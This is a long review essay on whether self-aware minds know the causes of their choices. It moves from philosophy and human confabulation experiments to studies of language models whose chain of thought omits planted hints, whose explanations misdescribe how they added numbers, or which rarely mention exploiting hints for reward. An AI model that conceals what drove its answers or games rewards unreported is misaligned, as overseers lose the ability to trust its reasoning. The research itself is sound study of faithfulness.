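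Chalmers also sees a weakness in explanations of this kind. The philosopher David Armstrong compared the mind to a stage trick in which a cloth hides a woman's head and the audience sees a headless woman. In the same way, Armstrong thought, people fail to perceive that consciousness is a brain process and so perceive that it isn't one. Chalmers objects that people don't usually mistake failing to see something for seeing that it is absent. For example, if someone blocks their view of a woman's head, they don't think her head is missing.

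The objection carries over to drives. A self-model that omits an aversion to shaking is incomplete, and it becomes wrong if it also attributes every detour to safety. The theories of Minsky, Graziano and Metzinger give good reasons to expect omissions, but weaker reasons to expect a machine to fill each gap with a falsehood, since its self-model could include the fact that some of its motives are probably missing.

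### Reading one's own mind like anyone else's

Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, expects people's beliefs about their own minds to contain falsehoods as well as omissions. He argues that people work out their own thoughts with the same mental faculty they use to work out other people's. This faculty interprets others from what they say and do. It can also use inner speech and mental images when interpreting oneself, but it has no direct access to judgments or decisions. A review of *The Opacity of Mind*, Carruthers's book on the theory, calls him the heir of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in 1949 that people find out about themselves in much the same way as they find out about others.

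If people know their own minds only by interpretation, Carruthers has to explain why self-knowledge feels direct. He answers that the mindreading faculty uses two shortcuts: if someone thinks they are in a certain mental state, they are in it, and if they think they are not, they aren't. These shortcuts save effort when interpreting what other people say about themselves, but when applied to oneself they rule out the possibility of error. People may also stop to consider what someone else meant by an ambiguous remark, or whether the speaker is lying. They rarely do this with their own inner speech, so they accept their first interpretation and never notice that they interpreted anything.

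In many experiments, people sincerely misreport their own minds, including the famous ones by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on the reasons for choices. Carruthers makes most use of another kind, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. For example, students who oppose higher tuition fees write in favour of them. The experimenters lead some students to feel that they have little choice, and have others sign a statement that they are taking part freely. Only those who think they chose freely later report weaker opposition to higher fees, or even support for them. Their essays are typically no better argued than the others, so they have probably not argued themselves into a new opinion.

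Carruthers thinks these students feel bad about freely arguing for something harmful, and choose whichever answer makes them feel better. The effect of question order supports him. If the first question is how important tuition fees are, the students say the fees are not very important, and then report the same opposition as before. A student who could directly observe their own opinion would know they were misreporting it, and lying should make them feel worse.

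If this is right, the experiments also show a drive influencing a self-report. The students answer as they do because they want to feel better, but they think they are simply reporting what they believe.

A philosopher commenting on Carruthers's essay raised two objections. The first is that someone who learned their beliefs only from inner speech could never have checked that the speech matched the beliefs. Carruthers can reply that the faculty applies its rules without needing to check them first. The second is harder to answer. The experiments show that people make mistakes about their own thoughts, but showing that self-knowledge is no better than knowledge of others requires comparing how often people are wrong about each.

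*Explaining our Actions* (Carruthers, 2025) extends the argument from thoughts to behaviour by challenging the everyday assumption that people act on their beliefs and desires. In *Which actions?*, a summary of part of the book, Carruthers argues that many actions have other causes. A professional tennis player starts to return a serve before consciously seeing where the ball is going. Afterwards the player might claim to have noticed the spin on the ball and chosen to hit it down the line, but made no such decision. Carruthers says that people readily interpret habits and emotional reactions in the same way, by fitting them to goals they know they have. His chapter on *Mental Actions* counts ideas that seem to come out of the blue as actions, so even a thought that appears to have no cause may be something the thinker did.

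His account of desire also allows for drives that nobody can feel. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he argues that to desire something is to represent it with some pleasure built in, and that pleasure can be unconscious. The gut, for example, sends the brain reward signals about sugar and fat that never reach awareness. Someone might choose a doughnut partly because of those signals and then explain the choice entirely by the taste, and paying closer attention to the taste would not reveal the signals.

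Even the words people use to describe themselves may be faulty. Carruthers argues in *Belief and Knowledge* that when a juror decides a defendant is guilty, she often forms an intention to think and act as if he is guilty, though she would call it a belief. A machine that learned to describe itself from human writing would presumably inherit such mistakes.

### Whether drives are among the things left out

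These theories don't imply that every self-model leaves out drives. Graziano and Metzinger expect a self-model to leave out mostly machinery, such as neurons suppressing one another, and a system could know what it wants without knowing about any of its machinery.

Several of these writers expect a self-model to include goals. Minsky argued that an advanced problem-solver has to plan by breaking a problem into parts and deciding how much effort each deserves, and that this requires it to represent its own goals and resources. Chalmers expects any intelligent system to benefit from representing that it has a certain goal. According to Metzinger, people can represent themselves as directed at a goal and can then represent that representation, which allows them to want to want something, or to stop an action before it begins.

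A planner needs access to the goals it plans with, but a drive can influence a machine without being one of those goals. If a self-model exists for control, whether it includes such a drive should depend on what would go wrong if the model left it out.

Agents sometimes benefit a good deal from knowing their own drives. In *The Will*, Carruthers describes a student who intends to study for a test but wants to play a video game. People who resist temptation often do so by changing their situation or shifting their attention, and the student can put the game in another room only if they know that it tempts them. A courier robot would be in a similar position if it had to get medicine across a river in five minutes and its planner kept proposing detours. It would have a practical reason to find out what was producing them.

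On an ordinary day, the robot delivers its parcels on time despite its aversion. It can predict its arrival times well enough by knowing that trips across the river take ten minutes longer. For this purpose, the false explanation, "bridges are unsafe", works as well as the true one, "I avoid shaking", because both predict the same detours.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when the city resurfaces a bridge. The robot expects to go round but drives straight across. A machine that learns from such surprises will improve its self-model, but it may still not identify its real motive. "Bridges are unsafe until somebody repairs them" would fit the new evidence almost perfectly. A self-model is useful for control if it predicts behaviour, and descriptions other than the system's real motive can do that too. The machine will reliably settle on the real motive only if it meets enough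 varied situations, such as the cobbled lane that has no bridge and no history of accidents.

A machine built for control is most likely to know the drives that conflict with its plans or keep surprising it, and least likely to know a steady drive that fits in with everything else it does. For control, knowing what its drives are is more useful than knowing which of them caused a given thought, and the machine hardly ever needs to know where they came from.

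Minsky's example of learning to read music shows how people can become unaware of what causes their particular actions. A beginner works out each note from memorised rules and can examine the next step before taking it. With practice, the musician plays faster and no longer consults the rules. Minsky compared this to a computer program translated in advance into instructions the machine can run directly, and he suggested that consciousness may be closely related to working from the rules. The courier robot's aversion to shaking never went through the beginner's stage, because training adjusted the planner directly and the robot never had a rule to consult.

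### Whether a designed machine would have the same gaps

The main objection to all these theories is that they describe accidents of human evolution. Brains evolved under tight limits on time and energy, and Carruthers holds that people interpret themselves with a faculty that evolved for interpreting others. An engineer could give a machine far more memory and connect its drives directly to its self-model.

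Minsky accepted part of this reply, agreeing that a machine cannot analyse exactly what it is doing at every step because it would never get past the first one. But he saw no logical obstacle to a machine understanding its own basic principles, or examining every detail of an earlier state that it has recorded. Working from records also avoids Metzinger's regress, since the machine does not have to track its own activity as it happens.

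The reply is strong against Carruthers, because nothing obliges a designer to make a machine guess its decisions from its own speech. It is also fairly strong against Metzinger. A designer could keep the earlier stages of processing open to inspection and label the self-model as a model, though the resulting machine might be aware of itself in an unfamiliar way. Metzinger predicts that a person whose whole self-model became recognisable as a model would stop feeling like a self. The online post *Is self-ignorance a prerequisite of human-like sentience?* similarly suggests that a mind that could perceive all the processes behind its thoughts would no longer attribute them to a single "I", so an AI that could read and alter its own program would be sentient in a very different way from people. Ignorance of one's own workings may therefore be necessary for feeling like a person, but it isn't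 necessary for self-awareness in the sense used here, which requires only that the machine have and use a representation of itself as itself.

The reply is much weaker against Minsky and Graziano, because on their theories the self-model is simple in order to be useful. However much memory it has, a machine with a billion internal numbers still has to pick out the few that matter to a decision, and a summary of those few discards the rest. The robot that could read the number 0.83 in its planner had access to all the detail and still did not know its motive.

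But a self-model that omits nearly everything can still include the robot's drives, since a drive can be summarized as briefly as "I avoid shaking." On Minsky's definition, a model is good or bad only for particular questions, which suggests that whether the self-model includes a drive depends on the questions it is used to answer. If the robot's customers ask why a parcel is late and accept any sensible answer, a self-model that contains "bridges are unsafe" is good enough. If engineers compare each answer with the planner's scores and correct the robot whenever the two disagree, the robot will do better with a self-model that mentions shaking. Training can also create internal structure that nobody designed, such as the workspace that researchers found in the language model Claude, but the existence of such a structure does not guarantee that a drive will reach it.

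What a self-model must cover depends largely on the machine's work and its makers, not on intelligence alone. Makers can test only for drives they suspect, and nobody suspected the robot's aversion to shaking because it came from worn joints on a few bridges.

A mind may also have no clear list of drives to find. Minsky (1984) warned against the common belief that we know what we want but just can't express it clearly. He thought this belief came from an oversimplified picture of ourselves, in which a pure, simple entity at the center of the mind has well-defined wishes. If he was right, a self-model that lists three clear motives may be oversimplified too, even if the machine reports it sincerely.

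## Experiments on whether people know why they choose

People are the clearest known case of self-awareness combined with general intelligence. If having both guaranteed introspective access to the causes of one's thoughts, people could reliably say why they chose one thing over another. Psychologists can test this by arranging the cause of a person's choice and then asking why they made it.

### Stockings, detergent and a swinging cord

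In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

Nisbett and Wilson were not sure why people favoured the right. They suggested that shoppers look along a table from left to right and hold off on choosing what they see first. If so, those who denied that position mattered were partly correct, because the order in which they looked, rather than position itself, influenced their choice. But any difference in quality they thought they saw was imaginary.

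In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. One pair was "ocean-moon", which Nisbett and Wilson expected to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight such pairs they used doubled the share of students giving the target answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

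When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably affected them. These answers had little to do with the real effects. For some target words, no students reported an influence, and for others, the number who reported an influence was more than twice the number who had probably been influenced.

In an older experiment, published in 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord moving, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea had come with images of monkeys swinging from trees. Before giving the real hint, Maier gave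 some people a useless one by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

People also blame things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a short documentary, in some cases with a power saw running in the hall. The noise made no detectable difference to the students' ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

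Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may have relied on a general idea of why people enjoy parties and checked only that their worst enemies weren't there. Carruthers gives a similar explanation for the errors people make about why they chose something.

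If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a stranger who knows only the outline of a situation should offer the same explanations as the person in it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction with an application for a job at a crisis centre. Women read versions that differed in five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the application guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. The table shows how closely the women's explanations correlated with the real effects and with the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

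| Rating | Women's explanations and real effects | Women's explanations and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. On the other three ratings, the women and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that even a correct explanation should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's, and claims of privileged access have to meet the same standard.

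Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong, so the studies cannot show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They also accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected.

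The same critique objected to the comparison with observers because two people can reach the same answer by different routes. A woman who introspected correctly about her rating of intelligence would agree with an observer who guessed well. The objection is weaker for liking, where both groups were wrong. But each correlation in the table compares averages for only five details, and some individuals may have known exactly what had influenced them even if their group's average was wrong.

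### The half of the brain that speaks

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied people in whom information about the cause of an action could not easily reach the part of the brain that explained it. To control their severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left half controls speech. Each half mainly controls the opposite hand and, as long as the eyes stay still, receives visual information from the opposite side of the scene.

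In the late 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which matched the snow. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, could see that he had chosen a shovel but had no information about the snow. The courier robot has a similar gap between its speech and its route planner.

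P.S. was self-aware and intelligent, yet he sincerely gave a false reason for his action. A defender of introspective access could reply that his self-knowledge was divided rather than missing, because the right half of his brain knew about the snow but couldn't say so. This reply does not apply to the shoppers, whose brains were intact. However, split-brain patients reveal little about how often other people confabulate, because few people have had the operation and in everyone else the two halves of the brain can exchange information freely.

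### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson showed that position influenced shoppers as a group, but they couldn't tell which shoppers it had influenced, because some of those who took the right-hand stockings would have taken them anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) devised a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. Three times per participant, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen.

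People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Including cases where people said later that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. People did no better when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues called the effect "choice blindness".

Some explanations fitted only the wrong face, as when someone who had chosen a blonde praised the woman's dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised a smile although the woman in the photograph now on the table looked solemn. Raters who did not know which faces the experimenter had swapped found the explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson (2006) also found very few differences in wording between the two groups of explanations.

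Similar wording is weak evidence that people also make up their reasons for real choices, since a grounded report and a confabulation can use the same words.

Hall (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace*. People tasted or smelled two samples, chose one, and were then asked to sample it again while explaining their choice. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

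People can also lose track of their opinions. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman on busing, which meant transporting children to different schools to achieve racial integration. High school students discussed busing in small groups, each including a student the experimenters had planted to argue against the others. Most of those who had supported busing turned against it. When asked to recall their original opinions, which they knew the experimenters had on record, they remembered on average having opposed busing all along. No student reported that the discussion had changed their position. If machines are similar, a machine whose drives have changed might sincerely say that it has always had its current drives.

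Some people who seem choice-blind may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested 64 people on a computer, with eight swaps each, and measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, the 41 participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pictures. The participants identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at the swaps they did not mention.

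Ten participants never objected during that experiment. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures. Anyone who gave reasons while knowing the pictures were wrong was not confabulating, because confabulation is sincere.

The second experiment, which used black-and-white faces like those in the original study, gives weaker support. Its 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. In both experiments, some people may not have worked out which pairs were swapped until they saw the sheet. The computer also made it easy to blame pressing the wrong key or a software fault, whereas a good card trick may persuade people they have misremembered.

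*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found in three experiments that people were more likely to report a swap when the experimenter seemed less reliable. So the original 13% probably understates how many people noticed, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Whether better questions help

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students to see whether a different kind of interview would help. They planned to swap three of each student's choices. After two of the swaps, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked why the student had chosen it, much as in the original study. After the other, an interviewer gave the photograph back face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked questions such as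 "When you see the pictures, what happens?" and never asked "why", because that question tends to produce justifications. The student turned the photograph over only after this interview.

The students detected 80% of the swaps after a guided interview and 33% after the ordinary question, even though the guided interview gave them far more time to forget. Both figures include some swaps that students identified only after hearing about the trick. The interviewers also knew which photographs had been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces, but the transcripts could not show the interviewers' expressions.

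A larger problem is that to detect a swap, a student only has to remember which face they chose, not why. The guided interviews produced detailed accounts of how students chose. Some said they had imagined laying one face over the other, like tracing paper, and others had imagined meeting the woman. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that these accounts are also reliable, because the students remembered the moment of choice well enough to detect the swaps. But someone can remember a face and still be wrong about what attracted them to it. The paper suggests comparing the accounts with recordings of eye movements, which could at least show which face a student looked at first.

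### When people are right about their reasons

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people know their reasons for choosing. Participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices, and compared them with the reported weights.

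The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a study of films, where participants had to watch the trailer of one they chose. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding people who relied on a single attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52, respectively.

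Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had used only one attribute or given equal weight to every attribute they considered. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% by chance.

Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for, under conditions that favored the observers. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made, and was paid more for describing more accurately how that person had chosen. The participants received no such bonus but still did better, with an average correlation 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films.

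This is good evidence that people have some privileged access to their reasons, but it does not prove that they introspect. Participants might have remembered similar choices from the past, or already known that they would hate a small home. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

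Many specialists would not have expected these results. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

A more recent result suggests instead that people often misjudge what drives their choices. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied in nine attributes, and also rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% gave a ranking whose top matched what their choices implied. But 27 choices give only a rough picture of a person's priorities. In simulations, Morris and colleagues needed as many as 100 to measure accurately how much weight one person gives each attribute.

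The people choosing homes had two advantages over the shoppers. The experimenters had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the attributes they had to report on were all listed in front of them. Nobody looking at stockings thinks of their place on the table as a reason to like them. People may know fairly well how much weight they give to the things they consider, and still miss influences they never thought to consider. The courier robot could likewise report exactly how it weighs speed against battery use and still leave out shaking.

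Morris and colleagues suggest testing this with subtle visual cues, which other research has found can change how people weigh attributes. If people who saw such a cue could accurately report the change, it would be hard to deny that they were introspecting.

### From people to machines

The shoppers were self-aware and intelligent, and something steered their choices without their knowing it. Even a few such people are enough to refute the claim that self-aware beings have introspective access to their drives by definition, or in every case.

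Morris and colleagues gave their participants a reasoning test and found no significant link between the scores and how accurately people described their choices. This counts a little against a defender, who might expect introspective access to improve with intelligence. But the measurements of individual accuracy were noisy, and the differences in intelligence between people may be tiny compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence.

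The experiments do not show that access is impossible or that people cannot learn to improve it. The people choosing homes seem to have had some access. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people might report accurately if they were coached in introspection or interrupted while choosing. Petitmengin's interviews make this more plausible, though they tested memory for faces rather than knowledge of reasons. Nobody seems to have coached shoppers and then asked them why they chose their stockings.

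We can also learn little from the human experiments about a machine whose designers have made its internal states readable. P.S. didn't know about the snow because surgeons had cut a connection, and an engineer could add a missing connection to a machine. A machine that learns to explain itself from human writing might still pick up the human habit of giving plausible reasons. Researchers have run tests of the same design on language models.

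Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by accident, while trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes. They detected it by counting choices, and a shopper who reads their paper learns about the habit just as any other reader does. This self-knowledge is inferential, but it can still be useful. The shopper can go through the stockings again in the opposite order, even if they have never felt any pull towards the right.

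## Whether language models name the real causes of an answer

Researchers can plant a cause in a language model's instructions, much as Nisbett and Wilson planted word pairs in a memory task. They can then ask the same model the same question with the cause removed, which no psychologist can do with a shopper. If the answer changes, the cause probably mattered, and they can check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

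Most of these experiments examine a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its final answer. Developers now train many models, known as reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought separate from the answer the user reads. Unlike the shoppers' explanations, which came after their choices, a chain of thought comes before the answer and may help to produce it.

### Planted hints

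In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models often picked that letter for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their reasoning never mentioned the pattern, and when the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

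In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a reasoning model's chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so the models were not omitting it to save space.

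Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it pointed to. The five hints that added text to the question did this 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought openly relied on the hint. Overall, 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the hint:

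| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags list this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young also used a looser method that accepted key phrases such as "the professor believes", which raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. So the models apparently almost always wrote about the professor, but often did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% under the stricter method, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests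 that its rate was higher because the new hints were more explicit and the judge applied a broader standard, and that the model itself may have changed.

Hint tests can also make models look less candid than they are, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model that alternates between two answers may switch to the hinted one by chance, and its explanation would then be correct to omit the hint.

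The final answers mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning did. Young's rough keyword count found mentions in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the answer. Only the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of these cases, only the answer in 0.5%, and neither in 11.8%.

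A chain of thought can mention a hint without recording that the model acted on it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only chains of thought that recorded a decision to tailor the answer. They tested 15 open-weight models, including large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with cues about the user's preferences, for example that the user was liberal or conservative. Each cue appeared in either the user's message or a software tool's output, and either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from documents such as emails and notes.

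All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the same text came from a tool or when they had to infer the preference. When both were true, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling, on their lower reasoning settings, each followed the preference without recording the decision in about a quarter of the eligible cases.

### A sum done one way and explained another

A planted hint is part of the text, so a model can mention it without knowing anything about its own workings. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for causes inside Claude 3.5 Haiku instead. They built an approximate copy of the model out of simpler parts called features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6. They then traced how the features affected one another when the model added 36 and 59:

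1. Some features respond to the approximate size of the numbers. Together they activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates another for a sum near 92.
2. In parallel, other features respond to the exact last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and it activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
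3. The two results combine. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answers 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same features at work, with no carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by having its weights adjusted until its answers came out right. If so, the model explains itself much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, by giving a plausible account of how anyone would reach such an answer. The model's claim to have used the schoolbook method was false, even if one reads the question as a request to show that 95 is correct, which that method does.

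This is a single case, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The approximate copy also misses some of what the model does. But they checked the role of the last-digit feature by changing it directly. The feature was also active when the model worked out the year in a journal citation, and when they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

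Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, adds 6 and 8 by computing in parallel the remainders the total leaves when divided by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers. The first three remainders are 0, 4 and 4. Together, all the remainders represent 14. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 8 and 6 in the same way and converts 14 into February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the paper behind this work, cautions that other models may not share the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating this helix. If any of these models explained a sum by saying it carried a digit, the explanation would probably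 be wrong too.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how a planted hint affected Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning. They asked it for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and gave the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Its written reasoning then multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4, as if it had calculated the cosine first. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the reasoning led to that one instead. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, however, the model did calculate it, as its written reasoning said. A reader could not have told from the form of the reasoning which of the two was genuine.

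### Three reasons why a cause may be missing

A model may leave out the cause of its answer because it has no access to that cause, because it has access but no habit of reporting it, or because it is reluctant to report it. The courier robot could tell a customer that bridges are unsafe, without mentioning shaking, for any of these reasons. Its speech system may receive no information about shaking, it may have the information but never have been trained to mention such things, or customers may have given it poor ratings whenever it admitted to disliking bridges.

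Planted-hint experiments alone cannot separate these reasons, because they record only what the model writes. A model that mentions a hint in its chain of thought clearly has access to it, so lack of access cannot be why the final answer omits the hint. The models only had to choose between four options, so they had little reason to discuss hints in their answers, although Young describes the omission as suppression. A model could also write about the professor without having any information about whether the professor's opinion changed its answer.

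Gema and colleagues tested whether 11 of their models could understand the cue, since an inability to do so would be the simplest kind of missing access. When asked directly which preference the material showed, every model was right more than 80% of the time. They also told all 15 models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, which should help if the models merely lack the habit of doing so. The difference in unrecorded influence between tools and user messages shrank in seven models and grew in four. In four of the seven, it shrank mostly because the models became less likely to acknowledge the influence of cues in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the difference by at most seven percentage points in either direction.

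On both of Young's counts, models acknowledged the stolen answer key more often than the data tags or the earlier conversation. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If models were reluctant to admit to anything improper, we would expect the opposite pattern. Developers may have taught the models to point out wrongdoing, which would lead them to report some causes and not others.

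In the arithmetic case, the model is unlikely to be hiding how it adds, because developers have little reason to teach it to do so. The most natural explanation seems to be that it lacks access to its calculation, but it might also have usable information about the calculation that its explanations never draw on. To find out, researchers would have to alter the calculation and see whether the explanation changed with it.

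### Whether training and longer reasoning help

According to research that Young cites, reasoning models acknowledge hints considerably more often than ordinary models. Size seems to matter much less. Among Young's 12 models, the number of weights used for each word had almost no relationship with how often a model acknowledged hints, and two models with 32 billion weights each had acknowledgment rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

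More reasoning helps some models record what influenced their answers. When Gema and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning from medium to high, unrecorded influence fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of cue. The model followed the cues about as often as before but more often recorded its decision to do so. This may be partly because the judge has more chances to find an admission in a longer text. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear improvement.

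Some training can also make models more open about what influenced their answers. In Anthropic's 2025 study, rewarding models for correct answers modestly increased how often they mentioned the hints they used, but the gains then levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. To produce the training data, an AI investigator found odd responses, edited the prompts, and measured what happened. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B wrongly described a piece of code that produces random numbers. When the investigator renamed the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. Karvonen and colleagues used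 thousands of these results to train two other models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B.

They then tested the models on hints, which the training had not targeted. In one test, a user asked whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly, and added an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said its verdict would change without the opinion, even when this was false. After training, it identified 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and wrongly claimed an influence in 9% of the others. Claude Opus 4.8, judging Qwen3-8B's verdicts from the same conversations, identified 67% and wrongly claimed an influence in 12%. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B identified none of its own cases before training and only 11% afterwards, while Claude Opus 4.8 identified 32%.

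Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at saying whether a hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. On more varied behaviour, the trained explanations often included confident but wrong predictions, which misled stronger models that relied on them.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models that predicted themselves well were using privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B on facts about its own behaviour and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same facts about Qwen3-8B, then repeated the experiment with the roles reversed. In both cases, the other model predicted just as well, so the accuracy seems to have come from the training data. A separate 2026 study that used only hints found privileged access in the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.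 Privileged access may be a fragile effect, or a model faced with varied tasks may need to learn how it generally behaves before any information from inside can help it.

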